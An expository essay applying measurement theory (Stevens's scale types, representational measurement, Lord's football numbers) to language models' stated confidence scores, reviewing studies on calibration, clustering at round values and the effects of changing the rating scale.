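# Whether the Numbers Language Models State, Such as Confidence Scores, Are Ordinal or Cardinal Measures

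## Stated confidence and the types of measurement scale

Stated confidence is the number a language model writes when someone asks how sure it is of an answer. Software can use it to decide whether to accept the answer, try again or leave the question to a person, and researchers use it to study how well models judge their own work. Other numbers people ask models for, such as a mark for an essay or a rating of the model's own mood, raise the same problem of interpretation.

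Suppose a model answers two questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1. A reader who treats these ratings as ordinal can conclude only that the model is more confident in its first answer, because a higher number means more confidence but the size of the gap means nothing. A cardinal reading also gives meaning to the differences between ratings, or to their ratios, so a reader could conclude that the step from 1 to 2 matches the step from 8 to 9, or that the model is twice as confident in its first answer. Both readings may be wrong, and the model may have written "2" only because a "2" tends to follow requests of that sort.

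### How a model comes to write a number

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software that runs the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or one sampled according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. Some models have a single token for "85", while others write "8" and then "5". With two tokens, the probability of 85 is the probability of "8", times the probability of "5" after "8", times the probability that no further digit follows.

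So the reader sees one draw from a distribution, and a second request may produce a different number. The softmax function also processes digits like any other tokens and does not place "2" between "1" and "3", so any order or spacing they have must come from what the model learned in training.

Prompts that ask models for their confidence vary in wording and scale. Most ask for a number from 0 to 100, a range that researchers have treated as neutral while experimenting with the rest of the prompt, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out. The prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) ask for either a "probability" or a "confidence", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 or from 0 to 10. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), each of four models saw the original question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, then chose among ten ordered classes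 from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests three formats on the same small models. The first asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third lets the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The third format doesn't mention confidence, but its scoring implies a threshold. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, which beats passing only when $p$ is above two thirds.

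These requests are for different kinds of number. Five labels are only ordered, while a class that covers the range from 0.2 to 0.3 also stands for a range of probabilities. A model's reply may not have the properties of the requested scale, and measurement theory has terms for describing those properties.

### Stevens's scales

Most later writers start from the classification of scales in Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured, using a loudness scale that Stevens had helped to devise as the test case. Its 19 members never agreed. Stevens thought they were arguing about the meaning of "measurement", which he defined broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then classified scales by how much their numbers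 can be changed without losing any of the information the scale carries. A change that preserves this information is called a permissible transformation.

Stevens listed four types of measurement scale in 1946: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. The table adds the absolute scale, a later refinement, and applies each type to the model that wrote 2 and 1.

| Scale | Permissible transformation | Example | What follows from 2 and 1 |
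|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers on football shirts | the answers fall in different categories |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | the model is surer of the first answer |
| Interval | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Celsius and Fahrenheit | it is surer by the same step as from 8 to 9 |
| Ratio | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | length, weight | it is twice as sure |
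| Absolute | only $x' = x$ | counts, probabilities | the values themselves, such as chances of 20% and 10% |

Each row allows fewer changes than the one above it and supports more conclusions. Temperature shows why the rows differ. The step from 30 °C to 40 °C equals the step from 50 °C to 60 °C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2.

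Probability belongs in the last row, as *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains: it has a natural unit, so nobody is free to choose another. A certain event has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. Double every number and certainty sits at 2. Square every number and the addition fails, since two halves no longer make a whole. (Writing 0.8 as 80% only changes the notation.)

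Whether a stated confidence counts as an error depends on the type of scale. Suppose a model writes 95 whenever its answers have an 80% chance of being right, and 80 whenever they have a 60% chance. Both numbers are too high if they are meant as probabilities, but they still rank the answers correctly, which is all an ordinal scale requires.

### What it takes to earn a scale type

Under Stevens's definition, any consistent rule for assigning numerals counts as measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell required a physical operation for combining objects, such as laying rods end to end, and concluded that sensations could not have fundamental measurement because they lack one. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), falls between these two positions. It defines a measurement scale as a mapping from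 objects to numbers under which relations among the numbers mirror observable relations among the objects. The scale type therefore depends on the relations found in the data, not on the use of numerals.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, divide measurement into two problems. The first is to show that a suitable mapping from observations to numbers exists, and the second is to show how nearly unique it is. The degree of uniqueness determines the scale type. If any increasing relabelling of the numbers would represent the observations just as well, the scale is ordinal, however many decimal places the numbers have.

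Even an order has conditions. Write $a \succsim b$ when the model is at least as confident in answer $a$ as in answer $b$. The relation must be connected, so that any two answers stand one way or the other, and transitive, so that $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$ together give $a \succsim c$. For any finite set of answers that is enough to supply a function $\phi$ with

$$a \succsim b \iff \phi(a) \geq \phi(b).$$

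One number per item cannot always represent a set of comparisons. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe a child who picks chocolate ice cream over licorice two times in three, licorice over banana two times in three, and banana over chocolate two times in three. Suppose each flavour had a strength $v$, and the child chose $x$ over $y$ with probability $v(x)/(v(x)+v(y))$. Then chocolate would be twice as strong as licorice, licorice twice as strong as banana, and banana twice as strong as chocolate. Chocolate would then be eight times as strong as itself, so no such strengths exist. If a model's comparisons of its own answers formed a cycle like this, no single number per answer could summarise them, even though the model would still state one if asked.

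An interval scale needs comparisons of gaps as well as of answers. The mapping must satisfy

$$(a,b) \succsim (c,d) \iff \phi(a)-\phi(b) \geq \phi(c)-\phi(d),$$

where $(a,b)$ stands for the gap between $a$ and $b$. The key condition, which Luce and Suppes give, is a swap: if the gap from $a$ to $b$ is at least as large as the gap from $c$ to $d$, then the gap from $a$ to $c$ must be at least as large as the gap from $b$ to $d$. The judgement that one gap is as large as another has to come from somewhere other than subtracting the numerals, or the argument runs in a circle. *Measurement in Science* gives the familiar case of a survey with answers from 1 to 7, where nobody has a reason in advance to think that 5 to 6 and 6 to 7 are equal increments of opinion.

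The classic way to establish a ratio scale is Campbell's, which requires an operation $\circ$ that combines two objects into one so that $\phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$. It is hard to imagine such an operation for two confidences. Conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out in 1964, can establish an interval scale without one. The researcher varies two factors that both affect the attribute and studies how a change in one makes up for a change in the other. One requirement is independence, which means that if the first factor's higher setting gives the higher result at one level of the second factor, it must do so at every level. A researcher could in principle vary how obscure a question is and how much evidence the prompt supplies, and check whether a model's confidence behaves this way. Probability offers a different route, based on how often the answers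 are right.

### A comparison of means that reverses

Treating ordinal confidence ratings as cardinal can make comparisons of their averages misleading. Suppose one model rates its confidence in two answers as 1 and 5, and another rates its two answers as 3 and 4. The means are 3 and 3.5, so the second model looks more confident. But if the ratings are ordinal, any other numbers in the same order would represent them equally well. Replacing 1, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives the first model ratings of 1 and 10, with a mean of 5.5, and the second model ratings of 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5. The first model now looks more confident, although neither model has changed.

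Some pairs of means keep their order under every increasing relabelling. If the second model had given 3 and 5, each of its ratings, taken in order, would have been at least as high as the first model's, so no increasing relabelling could have given it the lower mean. The order can change when each model has the higher rating at a different position, as in the example above. There, the first model has both the lowest rating and the highest, and which mean is higher depends on how large the step from 4 to 5 is.

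Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give an example in which boys may score significantly higher than girls on a test's original marks but not on the squared marks, even though squaring does not change any pupil's rank. Questionnaires in research on computer interfaces have the same problem, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that averaging ordinal answers cannot turn them into interval data. AI leaderboards also routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data when ranking models. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this produces systematic ranking inversions that more data cannot fix. The paper recommends a statistical model that estimates the thresholds between neighbouring scores instead of assuming that they are equally spaced.

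Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, but added that they are in error to the extent that the steps between values are unequal. Others have since argued that the statistics he ruled out for ordinal data usually agree with those he allowed. This is a fair defence of averaging when the steps are roughly even, but it requires evidence that they are, and that evidence is in dispute for a model's confidence ratings.

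### Lord's football numbers

A more radical objection is that scale types have no bearing on arithmetic at all. It is known mostly through Lord's (1953) two-page parable, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. Professor X teaches his students never to average test scores, because the scores are ordinal, but secretly averages them himself. After retiring, he sells numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 and complains that they are too low.

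A statistician adds up the machine's whole stock and finds a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The test is then

$$\frac{54.3 - 50.3}{16.0} \times \sqrt{1600} = 10,$$

and by Chebyshev's inequality a random sample lands that far out with a probability below $1/10^2$, whatever the shape of the distribution. So somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that shirt numbers are not even ordinal. "The numbers don't know that," says the statistician, and the professor goes home to check. Of more than a billion samples he draws, two have means as extreme as the freshmen's.

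Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered that if shirt numbers obeyed arithmetic, three copies of Bob Smyth, who wears No. 2, would add up to Joe Faguda, who wears No. 6. This objection doesn't explain why the statistician's conclusion was sensible. Zand Scholten and Borsboom explain that the test revealed how far someone had biased the machine towards low numbers, and nothing about the players. The machine's bias supports an interval scale, because if the outputs of two machines are mixed in equal parts, the mixture's mean falls halfway between their means, and this operation satisfies the axioms for such a scale. The same numerals were therefore nominal for the players but interval for the machine. Zand Scholten and Borsboom also report that Lord, in a 1954 follow-up, advised anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is ordinal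 at best to use nonparametric statistics, which use only the order of the data.

The reply also applies to language models. If a model's average stated confidence rises from 70 to 80 after an update, the model now writes higher numbers, and we can say so without a theory of scales. We need a further argument to show that its answers are now more likely to be right, and a different one to show that something inside the model has changed by a given amount. The same number may be a cardinal measure of one of these things and an ordinal, or worthless, measure of another.

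### Three positions and how to test them

One view is that the numbers are only habitual text: the model has learned that people usually give a high, round number when asked for their confidence, and it does the same whatever the question. Results from small models give this view some support. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that their three formats hardly agreed. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the 0–100 number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the number and that choice, all well below the 0.60 they had set in advance as the mark of a stable quantity. Most of the 0–100 numbers were close to the top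 of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the low correlations are weaker evidence against the labels than against the number.

A more generous position is that the numbers give only an order. Answers rated 80 are right more often than answers rated 60, but the 20-point difference has no meaning. The most ambitious position is that the numbers are probabilities, so 80 means an 80% chance of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises 2023 results from Tian and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback can state confidence that matches their accuracy better than their token probabilities do, though a plain request still produces overconfident numbers. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, models that had stated 90 or more still passed 26.8% of the time. With a true 90% chance of being right, answering would have earned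 0.7 points on average, compared with 0 for passing. Different positions may hold for different models, or for one model on different tasks.

Calibration is the property that the probability position requires. Write the stated confidence $c$ as a fraction. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it states,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p.$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the shortfall. Researchers sort $n$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence, for instance one group for each tenth of the scale, and in each group compare the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the mean stated confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

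$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC tests order. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and a model that rated answers at random would get 0.5.

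Take ten answers. The model states 0.9 for five of them, of which four are right, and 0.6 for the other five, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct one has the higher number in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Now change the numbers and leave the answers alone:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
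|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |

An increasing relabelling removes the calibration error but does not change AUROC, which depends only on order. ECE compares the stated numbers with frequencies, so it requires an absolute scale. The model in the last row always states its overall accuracy, which makes it perfectly calibrated, but its numbers are useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one.

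Ghosh and colleagues found a pattern close to that last row in real data. They compared confidence labels, converted to probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The labels had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement among samples had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the confidence from the labels never rose above 0.50 after calibration, which Ghosh and colleagues liken to a forecaster always predicting the historical average.

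## The few values models use, and what changing the scale does

When a model rates its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, most of its ratings fall on two or three of the 101 whole numbers. *Rescaling confidence* documents this in six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick and the smaller LLaMA-4-Scout, and a large and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. It also rated its confidence in each answer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the ratings. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

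| Model | Favourite value | Share of ratings | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at the favourite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
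| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Every model is overconfident at the value it states most often, by between 10 points (GPT-5.2) and 29 points (Qwen3-30B). Gemini 3.1 Pro states a confidence of 100 for more than two thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those answers are wrong. On MMLU, it is right 83% of the time when it states 100 and 82% of the time overall, so a reader learns almost nothing from a 100 beyond the model's average accuracy there.

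Other researchers find the same clustering in other models. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B on a set of film reviews. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), ratings from 33 models on MMLU also cluster at the top of the scale. The small models that nearly always report near-maximum confidence are a more extreme case. In the earlier *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), two of seven such models never reported confidence below 50 across more than 500 trivia questions.

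Entropy expresses the narrowness of a set of ratings in one number. If a model gives the value $v$ with frequency $p_v$, the entropy of its ratings in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

The entropy of the ratings is 0 bits when every rating is the same and $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits when all 101 values are equally common. *Rescaling confidence* reports entropies from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 bits for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A model that used four values equally often would reach 2 bits.

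Some of these published figures don't fit together. Divide Gemini's ratings into the 68.4% at its favourite value, the 23.7% at the next two values and the remaining 7.9%. Those three shares alone have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and separating the values within each group could only add to it, so 0.95 is too low. The AUROC that the paper reports for Gemini, 0.79, has a bigger problem. The paper's figures for TruthfulQA imply that Gemini gave 100 to about 75% of its correct answers and 58% of its wrong ones. Nothing outranks 100, so a wrong answer rated 100 can at best tie with a correct one. Even if all the other wrong answers ranked below every correct answer, AUROC would be only

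$$0.42 + 0.58 \times \frac{0.75}{2} \approx 0.64,$$

and the limits for the other two datasets are lower still. The clustering itself is safe, since other studies found it independently. But small differences in how well the paper's models separate right answers from wrong ones deserve caution.

### Why a new scale is a test

Changing the scale helps to show whether a number measures a quantity. Suppose a model has a degree of confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and expresses it on whatever scale the prompt sets, from $l$ to $u$. Its rating should then be

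$$r = l + (u - l)\,q,$$

rounded to a whole number. A 95 on the 0–100 scale would become 19 on a 0–20 scale and 98 on a 60–100 scale, much as 30 °C becomes 86 °F. A model could fail this test and still rank its answers correctly, so a failure counts against the cardinal reading first.

*Rescaling confidence* tests the six models on twelve other ranges. Some are coarser than 0–100, some have a raised lower bound and some have odd endpoints, such as 0–73 and 3–38. Every prompt defines the lower bound as no confidence and the upper bound as absolute certainty, which is enough information for a model that follows the instructions to convert its confidence to the new range.

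The share of ratings that are multiples of five shows how strong the models' bias toward round numbers is. In the table's comparison with chance, chance means picking every allowed number equally often. A rating counts as out of range if it falls outside the range by more than 5% of the range's width.

| Range | What a 95 should become | Multiples of five | Share expected by chance | Observed share | Out of range |
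|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 95 | 21 of 101 | 21% | 89–97% | 0–0.1% |
| 0–20 | 19 | 5 of 21 | 24% | 57–61% (two models, MMLU only) | 0–0.8% |
| 0–73 | 69 | 15 of 74 | 20% | 71–83% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 3–38 | 36 | 7 of 36 | 19% | 58–68% | 8.6–21.2% |

The models favor round numbers less on the odd ranges, but even on 3–38 they write multiples of five about three times as often as chance would predict. On 0–73, Gemini's ratings are clearly not exact conversions of its ratings on the standard scale. It writes 100 for 68.4% of its answers on the standard scale, and exact conversion would turn each of those into 73. At most 31.6% of its 0–73 ratings could then be multiples of five, but 82.4% are.

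These shares rule out exact conversion, but a model could still be converting its confidence and then rounding it, as a person might well do when writing 70 on a scale from 0 to 73. Conversion and rounding don't explain the out-of-range answers as easily. On the 3–38 scale, a rating above the range counts as a violation only if it is 40 or higher. Qwen3-30B violates the range on 21.2% of questions, Gemini on 18.3% and GPT-5.2 on 8.6%. A reader who sees a 90 on this scale has to guess which scale the model was using to interpret it.

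Raising the lower bound to 60 produces a different failure. The paper reports that the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings cover 12.4% of the 0–100 scale, or about 12 points. On the 60–100 scale, they cover only 7.2%, or about 3 points. If the model had converted its ratings to the new scale, they would still cover 12.4% of it, or about 5 points. If it had ignored the new lower bound and given the same numbers as before, they would still cover about 12 points. The other five models' ratings also bunch together more tightly. Rounding may account for part of this, because a five-point step is an eighth of a 40-point scale but only a twentieth of the standard one, so ratings that were distinct on the old scale can merge on the new one.

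The 0–20 scale has the opposite effect. On MMLU, the reported entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rises from 1.48 bits on 0–100 to 2.85 bits on 0–20, even though 0–20 has only a fifth as many values. The published entropies are unreliable, but the shares of GPT-5.2's most common values on MMLU limit the entropy of its 0–100 ratings to at most 2.6 bits, which is still below 2.85. Neither relabelling nor rounding a set of numbers can raise its entropy, so the model must give different ratings on 0–20 to some answers that it rated the same on 0–100.

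One possible explanation is that the model's confidence varies even when it writes 95 each time, and the unfamiliar scale reveals some of that variation. Another is that the new distinctions are noise. Deciding between them requires measuring whether the finer ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

### Is 0–20 a better scale?

*Rescaling confidence* compares the scales using the M-ratio, a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The paper converts each rating to a fraction of its scale's range, labels it "high" if it exceeds a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95, and calculates how often correct answers and wrong answers each get that label. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce those two rates. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, the model's sensitivity on the questions themselves. An M-ratio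 of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information the model had for answering, and 0 means they carry no information about which answers are right.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
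| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

All six models have their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, 0.03 to 0.07 higher than on 0–100. Accuracy on the questions differs by less than one percentage point among the five scales that start at 0, so the higher M-ratio is not simply the result of better answers. For GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU, the advantage also stays the same size when the software samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The paper recommends considering 0–20 in place of 0–100.

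The cut makes part of this comparison unfair. A rating has to exceed 0.9 to count as high when the cut is 0.9. On the 0–10 scale, a 9 is exactly 0.9, so only a 10 counts. On 0–5, only a 5 counts, but on 0–20, both 19 and 20 do. Some of the difference between the 0–10 and 0–20 results may come from this.

The comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales is fairer at this cut. High ratings on the 0–100 scale run from 91 to 100, but the models mostly write multiples of five, so these ratings are usually 95 or 100, equivalent to 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale. With the cut at 0.95, both 19 and 95 count as low. Under signal detection theory, meta-d′ should not depend on where the cut falls, but this holds only if confidence varies smoothly in the way the theory assumes. A model that gives the same number for half its ratings does not meet that assumption.

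The large drop in M-ratio on the 60–100 scale is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model keeps writing 95 on this scale, its rating becomes (95 − 60)/40, or 0.875, which now counts as low at either cut. Its "high" ratings are then mostly 100s. The lower M-ratio may mean that the ratings have become less informative, or only that the cut now divides them in a less useful place.

Cacioli's screen checks whether a model's ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones at a given cut. When ratings cluster, the result can depend heavily on the cut. With the cut at 50, most of the 33 models fail because nearly all their ratings are above it. With cuts of 90 to 95, most pass. Cacioli also cut each model's ratings at their median. When ratings equal to the median counted as high, 31 of the 33 models passed, and when they counted as low, 28 failed outright.

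Other studies do not identify a single best scale. *I-CALM* (2026) tests GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on 14,267 factual questions with four formats: a four-place decimal from 0 to 1, 0–20, 0–100 and a percentage. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), varies only from 0.34 to 0.36. ECE varies from 0.38 to 0.41, with decimals slightly better than the other formats and 0–20 no better than 0–100. However, these measures are not well suited to detecting a small improvement in how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The model got about 62% of the questions wrong while expressing high confidence, and this overconfidence accounts for most of both scores. Its 0–20 ratings did correlate slightly more closely with its token probabilities, at 0.59 versus 0.54 or 0.55 for the other formats.

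The remaining comparisons point in different directions:

- *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) finds that whole numbers from 0 to 10 work better than 0–100 for the small model Llama-3-8B on MMLU, as do verbal labels.
- *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares 0–1 with 0–100 for models that rate their confidence in their own judgements of other texts, and gets the best calibration from 0–100.
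- Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their test on a 0–9 scale. Qwen3-32B used seven of the ten values, mostly 8 and 9, and its ratings were about as useful for choosing which answers to reject as they had been on 0–100.

Changing the confidence format can also make models' answers less accurate. When Cacioli replaced the percentages with ten ordered classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven small models answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly. Those five had answered 59% to 76% correctly when they used percentages.

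The advantage of the 0–20 scale is therefore consistent within one paper, but it is modest and unconfirmed elsewhere. Given the problems with that paper's figures, the result justifies trying several scales on the model and task at hand, but not adopting 0–20 as a standard.

### Where the round numbers come from

*Rescaling confidence* attributes the clustering to token frequency. Numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 are common in training text, so models give them higher probabilities than neighbours such as 93, whatever the question. On this account, a 0–20 scale works better because it contains fewer of these common numbers, and models fail to adapt to a 60–100 scale because they treat the bounds more as words than as limits.

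To support this, the paper examines the token probabilities of LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B when they write a rating. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five hold 92.4% of the probability among the most probable tokens for LLaMA and 94.1% for Qwen. On the 0–20 scale, these shares fall to 67.3% and 69.8%. The shares correlate strongly with how often the written ratings are multiples of five (0.93 and 0.91).

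That correlation is weak evidence about the cause. The software chooses each written number from these same probabilities, so the numbers it writes must largely match them, whatever made the round numbers probable. The pattern would appear if round numbers were frequent in the training text, but also if a model estimated its chance of being right at 93% and had learned to round it to 95. *Rescaling confidence* does not test the frequency explanation. To do that, researchers would have to count how often each number appears in the training text, or train models on texts with different frequencies and see whether their most common ratings change.

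The paper's reversed prompt provides evidence against the strongest version of the account. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the paper swapped the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. The M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0–20 scale. Assuming the analysis flipped the ratings back before scoring them, a model that still wrote 95 whenever it was sure would have scored below zero. GPT-5.2 must therefore have mostly followed the new labels, so it responds to what the numbers mean. This result covers one model on one dataset, and weaker models may not be able to follow reversed labels.

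Requests for random numbers also show that overall frequency is not enough to explain the favourites. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number from 1 to $N$ and computed each number's probability directly from the token probabilities instead of sampling answers. The study compares base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. For numbers from 1 to 100, the typical base model gives the multiples of ten below 100 about 0.92 times the probability they would have in a uniform choice, while the typical tuned model gives them almost none.

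So tuned models avoid multiples of ten when asked for a random number, yet 90 and 100 are among their most frequent answers when asked how confident they are. If models produced these numbers simply because the tokens are common, they should produce them often in both cases. Ansari's models have at most 8 billion parameters and are not the six in *Rescaling confidence*, but they include Llama and Qwen models from the same general families.

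The favourite number also differs between models. When choosing from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model puts nearly all its probability on 17, while a smaller tuned version puts 99.7% on 15. Their base versions have no strong favourite. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari compares, the tuned model spreads its choices less evenly, but the tuned models do not converge on the same number.

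*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) used sampling to reach a similar conclusion, that the random numbers models choose most often do not simply follow how often numbers occur in the training data. People also tend to avoid multiples of ten when they try to pick at random, perhaps because such numbers don't look random. Models favour different numbers for other requests. In *CBEval* (2024), models marking student essays favoured 65 out of 100.

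A narrower version of the frequency account fits these results better. A model may have learned which numbers usually follow each kind of request, so that it writes 95 when asked about confidence, 65 for an essay and 17 for a random pick. This would explain why models use so few values, but not how a model chooses among them. It could write 90, 95 or 100 only because those numbers are common in answers about confidence, or it could treat them as steps on a coarse scale and pick the one that best matches its confidence.

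People who state their confidence or rate their health also favour round numbers. On a 0–100 scale of personal health described in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89% of people's ratings ended in 0 and another 9% in 5, so 98% were multiples of five, a larger share than for any of the six models on 0–100. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied a survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of future events. Each respondent rounded in much the same way from one wave to the next, and about half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Economists treat such answers as rounded reports of a real expectation, so a 70 from someone who rounds to tens stands for anything from 65 to 75. The same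 could be true of a model, so round numbers alone are not evidence against a cardinal reading. But rounding to the nearest five or ten moves a number by at most five points, so it cannot turn a 79% chance of being right into a stated 100.

### Why clustering makes ECE depend on the bins

Clustering also makes ECE less stable, because the result then depends heavily on how researchers divide the answers into groups, or bins. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the stated confidence, a bin $B$ adds

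$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B} (y_i - c_i)\Bigr|$$

to the total. The absolute value comes after the sum, so overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

Suppose a model states 0.9 for 50 answers, of which 47 are right, and 1.0 for another 50, of which 48 are right. It is underconfident by 0.04 at 0.9 and overconfident by 0.04 at 1.0. With ten bins of equal width, both values fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.9 to 1. The average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, they fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.04.

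ECE also depends on which bin gets the values that fall exactly on an edge, as round numbers tend to. *I-CALM* puts them in the bin above. If they went in the bin below, the 0.9s in this example would leave the top bin and ECE would be 0.04 even with ten bins. For a model like LLaMA-4-Maverick, whose most common rating is 90, this choice moves more than a third of the ratings to a different bin. Ratings spread evenly over the scale would rarely land on an edge.

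Real ratings show this effect. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU with the 0–100 scale, *Rescaling confidence* reports an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, ECE rises from 0.115 with ten bins to 0.145 with twenty. Going from ten bins to twenty splits each bin in two, which cannot lower ECE and raises it only if some values in a bin are too high and others too low. The order of the scales stays the same for both models, with ECE lowest on 0–20 and highest on 0–100, but the differences between scales change. GPT-5.2's ECE is 0.004 higher on 0–100 than on 0–50 with ten bins, and 0.017 higher with twenty.

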